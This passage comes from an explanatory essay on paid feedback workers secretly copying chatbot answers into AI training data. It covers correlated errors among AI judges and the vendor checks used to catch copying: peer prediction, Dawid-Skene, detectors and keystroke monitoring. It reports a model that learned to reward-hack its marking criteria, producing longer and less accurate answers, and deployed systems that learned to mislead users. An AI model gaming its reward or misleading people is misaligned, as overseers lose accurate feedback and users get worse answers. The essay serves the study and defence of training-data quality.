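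Even a small amount of copying might affect a model's style, much as a few hundred examples containing "serendipity" seem to have led the model in *The One-Word Census* to overuse the word.

A developer who uses AI to check the finished model may not notice that workers copied their answers from a chatbot. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that AI judges favour models trained on text written by the judge or a related model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges mark wrong answers as correct when they would have made the same mistake. If the judge were the same chatbot the workers copied from, the model's score would probably be too high.

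However, a chatbot's answer may well be better than what a tired worker would write in ten minutes. For a task with one correct answer, such as a maths problem, similar answers do little harm if they are right.

### When the copied work is a marking criterion

One bad criterion for grading a question can do more damage than one bad comparison, because training applies the criterion to every answer the model writes to that question. If the model answers the question 16 times on each of five occasions, the criterion affects 80 scores.

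If a criterion only requires mentioning the legal time limit, for example, an answer to a tenant's question about getting a deposit back could earn the point even if it gave the wrong limit. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives similar examples, in which a missing criterion leaves a factual error unchecked or a vague one lets a wrong answer pass. A criterion can also miss the purpose of a request. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) describes criteria based on a literal reading of "improve my Spanish", which reward lists of beginner's vocabulary. Training on such criteria would teach the model to respond to a request's wording and ignore its context.

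A model can get worse by learning to satisfy its marking criteria. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI trained a model on medical questions with an AI marker that usually applied the criteria correctly. Three leading AI models then compared its answers with those it gave before training. They preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they were shown the criteria, but preferred the original answers on 78.4% when they weren't.

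The trained model's answers were more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. On a seven-point scale, they gained about one point for completeness but lost nearly three for conciseness and almost one for factual correctness. This is probably because 90.2% of the criteria's weight rewarded including something, and only 8.6% depended on being correct or leaving something out. It's much easier to list what a good answer should mention than to foresee every way it could go wrong.

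The judges in this experiment were AI models, which might share a bias against long answers, and the researchers ran each version of the training only once. Careless wording also isn't the only possible cause of such results. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports an experiment that kept the wording of every criterion and changed only how they combined into a score. Grouping the criteria so that an answer had to satisfy several at once recovered a third of the lost quality, and marking against the list as a whole recovered nearly 40%.

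If a worker has a chatbot write the criteria, AI judges that use them may be less accurate. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared criteria written by AI models and by human experts on 1,147 pairs of answers. AI judges were about 27 percentage points more accurate with the experts' criteria. The models could turn explicit instructions into criteria but often missed what a request implied, such as the need for rest stops on a walking tour for elderly people. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of this research, concludes that bad criteria can be worse than none.

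The pairs in *RubricBench* were deliberately hard, so the gap on ordinary questions is probably smaller. The gap may also close, since *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) describes a method that cut it from 24.1 points to 0.3 on the same test, although human criteria remained better on safety. But a worker in a hurry is more likely to paste the question into an ordinary chatbot than to use a specialised method.

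### What the developer loses

When a worker secretly submits a chatbot's answer instead of their own, the developer loses an independent check. If two workers in different countries paste the same question into the same chatbot, the developer gets the same opinion twice, as if one person had used two accounts.

Asking different chatbots helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as judges of which answer was better. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time on RewardBench. But they made the same mistakes together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. The researchers convert this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

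n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 are worth about 1.4 independent ones. A group of ten weaker judges had a correlation of about 0.21 and was worth 3.5.

Kohli found something similar with nine judges from seven families of models, on tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The nine were worth 2.2 to 2.5 independent judges. Human annotators also shared mistakes, but less often, and were worth 4.0 to 5.8. On one set of 1,000 items, all nine models were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, so the problem may grow as models improve.

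The developer also loses evidence of what people want. When the question is which of two replies people would rather receive, a person can report their own preference, but a chatbot can only predict what people prefer. This difference doesn't matter when the task is checking a sum.

Chatbot-written labels can distort a reward model even when the chatbot correctly predicts which reply most people prefer. In a hypothetical case, 55% of people prefer a short reply and 45% a long one, and the chatbot always picks the short one. If 30% of the labels come from the chatbot, the short reply gets 68.5% of all labels. The gap between the reward model's scores for the two replies rises from 0.20 to 0.78. The model therefore overstates a nearly even split as a fairly strong preference, which disadvantages people who like long replies.

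### The case for AI feedback

AI feedback isn't necessarily worse than human feedback. Gao and colleagues list published error rates for both. On one set of conversations, crowd workers' choices were wrong 19 to 37% of the time and AI models' choices 15 to 34%. Those figures come from 2023, and the best models have improved a great deal since. A rater who has three minutes and no knowledge of chemotherapy might well give the developer better feedback by asking a chatbot.

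The advantage depends on the task. The three leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested were correct on about 92% of RewardBench comparisons but only 71% of a set of safety comparisons. A chatbot may therefore be a good substitute for a rater on one project and a poor one on another.

Developers also use AI feedback openly. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model judges answers against written principles. Automated marking against criteria is now common too. Shapira and colleagues see their results as a reason to consider such methods, since the bias towards agreement comes from human preferences. Developers can also remove some errors by filtering the data. In the Google experiment, discarding the least certain comparisons improved the model even though it removed more than half of the data, except when the errors were completely random. But that filter relied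 on the model that defined the right answers, which real developers don't have.

### Why it matters that the developer doesn't know

A developer who uses AI feedback openly can choose the model, write its instructions and test it for known biases, but one who buys it unknowingly pays human rates for feedback from whatever chatbot the worker used.

Secret copying also undermines the checks that make openly used AI feedback safer. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find out how accurate AI judges are and which mistakes they share. People would normally label these examples. If an AI judge is right 90% of the time and the trusted labels are all correct, it scores 90%. If 30% of those labels are secretly copied from the same judge, it scores 93%, because its mistakes on those examples are counted as correct answers.

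Agreement between human and AI labels confirms very little if the human labels were copied from an AI. A modest amount of copying might therefore do more harm in a small set of test examples than in a large set of training data.

### Faults in released models

No public investigation has traced a fault in a released model to careless or AI-written labels from paid workers. In the nearest documented case, which involved a different kind of feedback, OpenAI attributed a model's worsened behaviour to training that gave too much weight to short-term preference signals, according to Shapira and colleagues. Chandna and colleagues say that systems in public use have learned to mislead people because developers optimised for feedback from users, which they distinguish from the work of paid annotators.

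The lack of a proven case is only weak evidence that bad labels do no harm. Outsiders can't see which labels a company used, and the biases that bad labels would produce, such as a preference for long, agreeable or confident answers, also arise from sincere human feedback.

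## Which checks keep human feedback honest?

Data vendors can test workers' answers, watch the workers, or change the job so that they have less reason to take shortcuts. The tests are fairly good at catching people who guess, but many miss people who copy from a chatbot, and some reward copying. Better pay and contracts might prevent more of these shortcuts, but hardly anyone has measured how they affect the data.

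### Questions with known answers

The simplest test is to mix in questions whose answers the vendor already knows. Suppose a vendor includes ten comparisons in which one reply is clearly better, and keeps only workers who get at least eight right. Someone who guesses at random has a 5.5% chance of passing.

An honest, careful worker who gets 80% of such questions right would fail this test about 32% of the time. With 20 questions and a pass mark of 14, the same worker would fail only 9% of the time, and a guesser would still have only a 6% chance of passing. But the vendor would pay every worker for 20 answers it already had.

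A chatbot user may well do better than the honest worker. If the chatbot gets 95% of the questions right, a person who copies all ten answers has a 99% chance of passing. The vendor could choose questions that chatbots tend to get wrong, and one such question might catch the users of several chatbots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that on one leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. But the vendor would have to keep replacing these questions as the models improved. And a question about which of two replies people would prefer may have no known answer.

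Other checks only test whether the worker is paying attention. In *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), a study in which people labelled posts about well-being, three items in every 30 told participants which label to choose, an instruction chatbots can easily follow. The researchers discarded the work of anyone who failed two of the three.

Xu and Malkin got better results from odd questions that a chatbot answers differently from a person. When they asked people whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected AI users named a scientist, such as Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, but only one of the other participants did. When they asked for the shape of a red ball, 41% of the suspected users wrote more than one word, compared with 6% of the others. Such questions will probably stop working once people know about them, and it would be unfair to dismiss someone just for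 naming a scientist.

A vendor can also look for contradictions in a worker's answers, which doesn't require knowing the right answer. It might show the worker the same two replies twice, some time apart and with the sides swapped. A worker who guesses at random has a 1.6% chance of being consistent on all six of six such pairs, though honest workers will sometimes change their minds when the replies are about equally good.

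Consistent answers can still be wrong. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tests AI models on opposite claims, for instance that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, but a model that accepts only the false one doesn't contradict itself. A worker who copies a chatbot's consistent mistakes would likewise pass a consistency check.

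### Repeated labels and estimates of accuracy

When several people label each item, a vendor can estimate how accurate each of them is, even if it doesn't know any of the answers. The standard method comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to estimate the errors people make when they compile patients' records. The method has four steps:

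1. Guess the true label of each item, usually by majority vote.
2. For each worker w, calculate π_w(j, g), which is how often the worker chose label g when the true label was j. Also calculate P(j), the share of items whose true label is j.
3. Recalculate the probability that each item's true label is j. This is proportional to P(j) multiplied by π_w(j, g_w) for every worker who labelled the item, where g_w is the label that worker chose.
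4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the new probabilities, until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose the method estimates that one worker is right 90% of the time and two others 60% of the time, and that both labels are equally common. The first worker chooses A and the other two choose B. A majority vote would pick B, but the method gives A an 80% chance of being right, because the probability of A is proportional to 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 and the probability of B to 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036.

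The improvement is often smaller than this. In *Finding the Ground-Truth from Multiple Labellers*, McCluskey, Enshaei and Hasan (2021) varied the number of workers, their expertise, and the numbers of possible labels and items. They found that this kind of method beat majority voting only under certain conditions and often made no major difference.

The method normally assumes that workers make mistakes independently, and copying breaks that assumption. For example, five workers might be choosing between two possible answers. Two are honest and right 80% of the time, while three copy a chatbot that is right 70% of the time. The three copiers always form a majority, so step 1 treats the chatbot's answers as correct. Step 2 then scores the copiers as 100% accurate and the honest workers as only 62% accurate. Repeating the steps doesn't correct this, because step 3 now relies entirely on the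 copiers' answers.

Experiments with AI judges suggest the problem is hard to fix by weighting votes differently. Kohli found that a majority vote of nine AI judges was right on 72% of one set of items, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right on about 94%. Across four datasets, Dawid and Skene's method and a vote weighted by accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap, even with access to the correct answers. Workers who used a mixture of chatbots would probably create a similar problem.

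Estimating accuracy can also be unfair to people with unusual but sincere preferences, because it treats disagreement as error. McCluskey and colleagues describe an alternative, CrowdTruth, which penalises a worker less for disagreeing on an item that divides everyone. That would be fairer to someone like Aman, the moderator from Tigray whose bonus fell because of ambiguous posts. But it wouldn't help an honest worker outvoted by copiers, because their matching answers make the item look clear.

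### Paying workers for agreement

Peer prediction schemes pay workers according to how their answers compare with other people's. One scheme, correlated agreement, pays for a match on the same item and deducts the same amount for a match on two different items. Two people who always click the left-hand reply therefore earn nothing overall, whereas a scheme that only paid for matches would reward them every time.

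For example, suppose the payment and the deduction are both $1, honest workers are right 80% of the time, and the chatbot is right 70% of the time. If each reply is equally likely to be the better one, a worker's average payment per item is:

| | Colleague works honestly | Colleague guesses | Colleague copies the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Worker is honest** | 18 cents | 0 | 12 cents |
| **Worker guesses** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
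| **Worker copies the same chatbot** | 12 cents | 0 | 50 cents |

Two honest workers give matching answers 68% of the time on the same item and 50% of the time on different items, which earns them 18 cents. Two copiers always match on the same item and match 50% of the time on different items, so they earn 50 cents without doing the work. If more than about 14% of a worker's colleagues copy and the rest are honest, copying pays better than honesty, even before counting the time it saves.

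Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) anticipated this problem in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, before chatbots were common. In their main example, students mark one another's essays and can agree without reading carefully if they all base their marks on length or the number of grammatical mistakes. The researchers proved that when people share an easy signal like this, no general scheme based only on their reports can guarantee that honest effort is always the most rewarding arrangement for everyone. A chatbot provides such a signal for almost any task.

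### Allowing for the chatbot's answers

A vendor can reduce the reward for copying a chatbot's answers by asking the chatbot the same questions. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) adapts correlated agreement to do this. The method sorts the items by the chatbot's answer, then compares how much two workers agree on the same item with how much they agree across different items to which the chatbot gave the same answer. Workers score well only if they agree with one another in ways that the chatbot's answers can't explain.

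In the example, two copiers whose chatbot answers exactly match the vendor's would now earn nothing, because their answers would always agree within a group, whether compared on the same item or on different items. Two honest workers would still earn about 15 cents.

Real chatbots don't always give the same answer twice, so the researchers checked how well this worked in practice. One of their datasets contained 10,461 comparisons of two AI answers, each rated by four people. Others contained ratings of whether social media comments were hateful, offensive or toxic. The researchers replaced some of the workers with simulated cheats who copied GPT-4, guessed, or usually gave the most common label. They measured how well each method ranked the real workers above the cheats, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

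On the comparisons of AI answers, the new method averaged 0.85, ordinary correlated agreement 0.70, Dawid and Skene's method 0.68, and counting matches 0.65. In the worst tenth of trials, the new method scored 0.77 or less, while the other three scored 0.43 or less, which means they tended to rank cheats above honest workers. The new method's advantage over correlated agreement was much smaller on the social media comments, where it scored 0.85 to 0.94 and correlated agreement scored 0.84 to 0.92.

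This is the most promising check for tasks that involve clicking rather than writing, but vendors shouldn't dismiss anyone based on the score alone. Some of the real workers scored lower than the average cheat, perhaps because their items were difficult or because they were cheating themselves. The method also works less well if workers use a different chatbot from the one the vendor uses to calculate the score, so Zhang and colleagues suggest calculating it with several likely chatbots and using the lowest result. If there are only a few copiers, or each uses a different chatbot, older methods can do better.

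The simulated cheats also behaved more simply than real ones might. The method's main guarantee covers people who copy or guess on some items and work honestly on others, but not those who work out their own answer and then blend it with the chatbot's. If chatbots become much better than people at a task, agreement among people may reflect their shared mistakes.

### Spot checks by trusted evaluators

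Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown propose a simpler scheme. A trusted evaluator, such as a teaching assistant, marks a random selection of items. Workers earn more for matching the evaluator on those items and get a fixed payment for the rest. The researchers proved that this needs fewer trusted marks than combining spot checks with peer prediction, under a condition met by all the suitable peer-prediction schemes they knew of. They had also used such a system successfully over three years of a large university class.

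The bonus needed depends on how accurate the shortcut is. Suppose an honest comparison takes two minutes longer than a shortcut, time worth 30 cents at $9 an hour, and a trusted evaluator checks one item in ten. For a worker who is right 80% of the time when working honestly, the bonus for matching the evaluator would have to be more than $10 to make honest work pay better than guessing. It would have to be more than $30 if the worker could instead copy a chatbot that is right 70% of the time. No bonus is large enough if the chatbot is right at least 80% of the time.

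A check that rewards only correct answers gives workers a reason to use a chatbot when it is more accurate than they are. The vendor then has to decide whether it wants accuracy or a person's own judgement, because a spot check can't secure both. Spot checks also depend on the evaluator being honest, and a trusted evaluator with a long queue may want to use a chatbot too.

### Detectors and human reviewers

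Written answers give a vendor more to examine, but automatic detectors make too many mistakes to justify dismissing workers on their results alone. Suppose 100 of 1,000 workers use AI, and a detector catches 80 of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the honest workers. It would flag 125 people, and 45 of them (36%) would be innocent.

Detectors' bias against people writing in a second language could make this much worse. If the detector wrongly flagged 20% of the honest workers, 180 of the 260 people it flagged would be innocent. Kenyans who learned formal English at school would be especially at risk of being wrongly flagged.

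OpenAI's projects ban AI detectors and rely on human reviewers. According to Cox, the reviewers look for repeated words, punctuation typical of AI, such as too many dashes, and work finished very quickly. Honest people can show any of these signs. Because the reviewers keep their reasons secret, an innocent person can hardly answer the accusation.

Reviewers can still help decide which work to look at more closely. In Xu and Malkin's study, two people independently judged whether each participant's answers came from AI. They agreed fairly well, and 80% of the people they suspected had also shown suspicious copying or admitted using AI. But the answers of 11 participants with such evidence against them looked human to the reviewers. Xu and Malkin expect these judgements to become less reliable if people start asking chatbots for less polished answers.

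Many researchers act on weak evidence when they suspect workers of using AI. Of the 44 who told Velutharambath and colleagues that they had noticed AI use in their studies, 17 had rejected submissions, 17 had blocked workers and seven had withheld payment. Only five had used a detector. A worker can therefore lose pay for hours of work because someone thought the writing sounded like a chatbot.

### Watching the screen and the keyboard

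Software that records copying and pasting provides better evidence than writing style. Xu and Malkin flagged anyone who either copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted at least ten words from elsewhere, or pasted something for every open question. One participant pasted text containing "Ask ChatGPT", a label from the chatbot's page, and deleted the label before submitting the answer.

Cruder signals were less useful. About 31% of participants copied or pasted something at least once, but some of them may only have been looking up an unfamiliar word. Suspected AI users switched browser tabs more often than other participants, but many people who showed no other sign of using AI also switched often. Both groups clicked the mouse about equally often.

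Even good software misses a worker who reads the replies aloud to a chatbot on a phone and then clicks the one the chatbot picks. Blocking copying altogether also has drawbacks. When Xu and Malkin blocked it on Mechanical Turk, they estimated that at least 27.5% of participants still used AI, although this was far below the 84% they had suspected without the block. In addition, 29% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies, and nearly 14% sent no keystroke data, probably because they had tampered with the monitoring.

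An experiment by Veselovsky and colleagues is better evidence that prevention can work. Asking workers directly not to use AI and making it harder to copy text together cut estimated AI use by almost half. However, blocking copying also removes one of the best clues vendors have about who is still using a chatbot.

Monitoring also reduces workers' privacy. Random screenshots like those Outlier used can capture private messages or bank details on a home computer. Xu and Malkin told participants exactly what they would record and paid everyone, including those they suspected. Feedback workers often have much more to lose. If a vendor wrongly flags a worker and withholds a week's pay, the worker bears nearly all the cost of the mistake.

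### Identity checks

An identity check makes it harder for one person to open many accounts, but it can't show who uses an account afterwards. Repeating the check at random times, for instance by asking for a live photo, would make it harder to rent out an account. But workers would have to give the vendor more sensitive data, and families who share an account for innocent reasons might lose it.

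Checking that users are human would not screen out the people described in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. It reports that a researcher named Litman found people buying and selling Mechanical Turk identities on Facebook. Litman concluded that apparent bots were usually people in other countries who spoke little English and wanted to earn money from surveys.

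Those tests have since become more useful because software can now operate a web browser by itself. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a study in which 98% of people on Prolific passed a check involving a video, compared with 17% of 240 attempts by AI agents. This may not last, since *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) notes that AI models could already solve a set of psychological tests that other researchers had proposed the year before. Even a perfect test would show only that a person was present, not whether they were copying from a chatbot.

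### Pay, deadlines and contracts

Changing the job could reduce the temptation to cheat. Hourly pay removes the direct reward for finishing sooner, but it won't help much if managers still demand speed, as they did at GlobalLogic. Hourly pay would need to come with time limits based on how long careful work takes, which the vendor could measure by timing its own staff on a sample of tasks.

A secure contract gives workers more to lose. In the earlier example of a $3 task, workers were better off being honest if they stood to lose at least $117 in future earnings. A 12-week contract for 20 hours a week, at $3 an hour more than the worker could earn elsewhere, is worth an extra $720 at the start. But that amount falls as the contract nears its end, so the vendor would need to offer good workers a reasonable chance of renewal.

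Appeals would strengthen the same incentive, because honesty protects a worker's income only if honest workers can keep their accounts. AlgorithmWatch reports that Kenyan workers scored by software on speed and accuracy have little chance to contest the results. An appeal would need a person who hadn't made the original decision, some account of the evidence, and payment for the work if the accusation was wrong. Revealing the evidence would help some cheats avoid detection, but that seems better than dismissing people who can't defend themselves.

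Some workers also leave after years of work with nothing to show other employers. One told AlgorithmWatch that despite keeping several CVs for online tasks, he effectively had "no CV". If vendors issued a record of good work that other employers recognised, it could serve the same purpose as a well-reviewed account did in the essay trade. However, a false accusation could then follow a worker from one employer to the next, which would make fair appeals even more important.

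These reforms are easier to defend as fair treatment than as ways to improve data. No known experiment has randomly assigned feedback workers to better pay, longer deadlines or secure contracts and then measured the quality of their labels. When Velutharambath and colleagues asked researchers about the effects of AI use, only two of the 127 whose answers they analysed offered the opinion that fair pay, meaningful tasks or realistic time limits reduce it.

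The little data on whether higher fees per task reduce AI use is mixed. On Prolific, Xu and Malkin offered a five-minute survey and a ten-minute one, both at $15 an hour, so the longer one paid twice as much. They suspected AI use by four of the 50 people who took the short survey and one of the 50 who took the long one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Sehgal and colleagues found more AI use in better-paid studies, though those may have involved more tedious work. So there is no good reason to think that raising the fee for each task would be enough by itself to prevent AI use.

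### Permitted AI use and legal access

A vendor could allow some uses of AI and ask workers to report them. For example, it could let workers use a chatbot to correct grammar in an explanation but not to choose the better reply. The developer could then give AI-assisted answers less weight, or leave them out of the small sets of trusted examples used to test AI judges.

Researchers are fairly open to allowing some AI use. Of the 120 who told Velutharambath and colleagues when it was acceptable, 61 described situations where some help would be fine, most often with grammar, and only 14 said it was never acceptable. But just one of the 44 who had noticed AI use said their study explicitly allowed it, so researchers have very little experience of how well such a rule works.

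People will report AI use only if they believe it's safe. Xu and Malkin promised that admitting it would not affect anyone's payment, but on Mechanical Turk only 19 people admitted it, fewer than half of the 41 they suspected, and on Prolific nobody did. A vendor that has dismissed people for using AI would probably find it even harder to persuade workers that they can be honest.

Giving workers in excluded countries legal access would remove one reason to borrow an account. A Kenyan who could register as a Kenyan would have a reputation to protect, and the developer would know whose judgement it was buying. The vendor would have to test people individually instead of rejecting a whole country. But if it still paid Kenyans much less than Americans for the same task, some would keep renting American accounts. No published study compares the quality of feedback before and after a vendor opened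 its platform to an excluded country.

### Would it help to exclude former essay writers?

Screening out former contract-cheating writers probably wouldn't work. Vendors would struggle to identify them, since CVs are a poor guide to who has written essays for students. Asking applicants directly would be worse than useless if admitting it led to rejection, because it would exclude only the former writers who answered honestly.

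Even a fairly accurate screen for former essay writers would achieve very little on the figures used earlier. Suppose 200 of 10,000 applicants once wrote essays for students, and 27% of them would take shortcuts, compared with 20% of everyone else. If the vendor rejected half of the former writers, it would turn away about 27 people who would take shortcuts and 73 who would work honestly. The share of all workers taking shortcuts would fall from 20.14% to 20.07%. The 27% is a guess based on research on Indian nurses, because nobody has measured whether former essay writers give worse feedback.

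Some of the people turned away would be very good at the job and have skills that vendors otherwise have to teach or pay a lot for.

Vendors have more reason to worry about people who recently made a living by disguising AI text, because they may be harder to catch. But a vendor can test for what it cares about by giving every applicant a short supervised task and asking them to explain their answer. It could also hire some former humanizers as reviewers. They know how writers hide a chatbot's work, and they would have less reason to conceal that experience if it helped them get a job. No vendor is known to have tried this openly.
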